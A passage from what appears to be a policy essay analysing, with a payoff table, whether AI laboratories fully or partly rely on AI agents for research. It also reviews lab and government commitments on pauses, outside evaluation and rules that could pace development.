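If B relies partly, A gets 15 from full reliance and 13 from partial reliance. If B relies fully, A gets 10 from full reliance and 8 from partial reliance. Full reliance is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore rely fully and get 10, although they would each get 13 if both relied partly.

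This happens only if the lead is worth more than 3 units, which is how much better partial reliance is for a laboratory on its own. With a smaller lead, both would hold back without any agreement. If both laboratories believed q was only 5%, each would prefer full reliance anyway, so an agreement to hold back would not benefit them.

The laboratories might do better if they faced the choice repeatedly. Suppose each holds back as long as the other does, but switches permanently to full reliance once the other breaks the arrangement. A laboratory that breaks it gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in each later one, so holding back is worthwhile if each laboratory values the next round at least 40% as much as the current one. The arrangement fails if either laboratory can't see what the other is doing, or if one round is enough to win a permanent lead.

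A rule with penalties is another way out. The expected penalty for secretly relying fully on AI has to be more than 2 units. If inspectors catch half of the violations, the fine has to exceed 4, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 20. Reliance is hard to observe from outside, but comprehension audits could give a rival or a regulator evidence of how much the staff still understand.

### What laboratories and governments have promised

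Anthropic expects to join a pause if its main rivals verifiably do so too. It argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in front, much as A in the table moves from 10 to 8 if it holds back while B carries on. A meaningful pause would need several laboratories in several countries to take part and agree on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Verification is the hardest part, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic points out that arms control agreements took decades to build and says there isn't that much time.

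Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. It included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, until version 3.0 removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to the table, a laboratory that expects its rival to carry on would make the same choice, although this match doesn't show that competition was Anthropic's only reason.

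Coordination has advanced furthest on outside inspection. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic called on governments to require this. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. They also describe proposals for pacing development, including a limit on computing power for research into new capabilities and a compulsory delay before a new model may do AI research.

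Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls and an external auditor but is not legally enforceable, according to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. The United States also announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported, but neither is an agreement to slow down.

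### Which limits a rule could move

No law can make people read faster, shorten the years a researcher needs to become an expert, or reveal a fault that nobody has thought to look for. As long as the AI's work is sound, a laboratory that wants people to understand its research will always produce less than one that doesn't.

Rules affect how much of that loss becomes a competitive disadvantage. If every laboratory had to spend one day in five on unaided work, all would lose output, but none would fall behind another for that reason. Similarly, a compulsory delay before new models may do research would give staff at every laboratory the same time to study what earlier models produced. Rules that covered only one country would remove the disadvantage among its own laboratories, but not against competitors abroad.

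Rules could also help laboratories learn more before they commit. At present, each laboratory discovers most of its agents' faults through its own use, so a cautious one may discover fewer. If all laboratories had to report serious failures in AI-generated research, a partly reliant laboratory could learn from the mistakes of a fully reliant one. In the two-year example, the partly reliant laboratory would then be more likely to find the fault while the cost of leaving is still 5.
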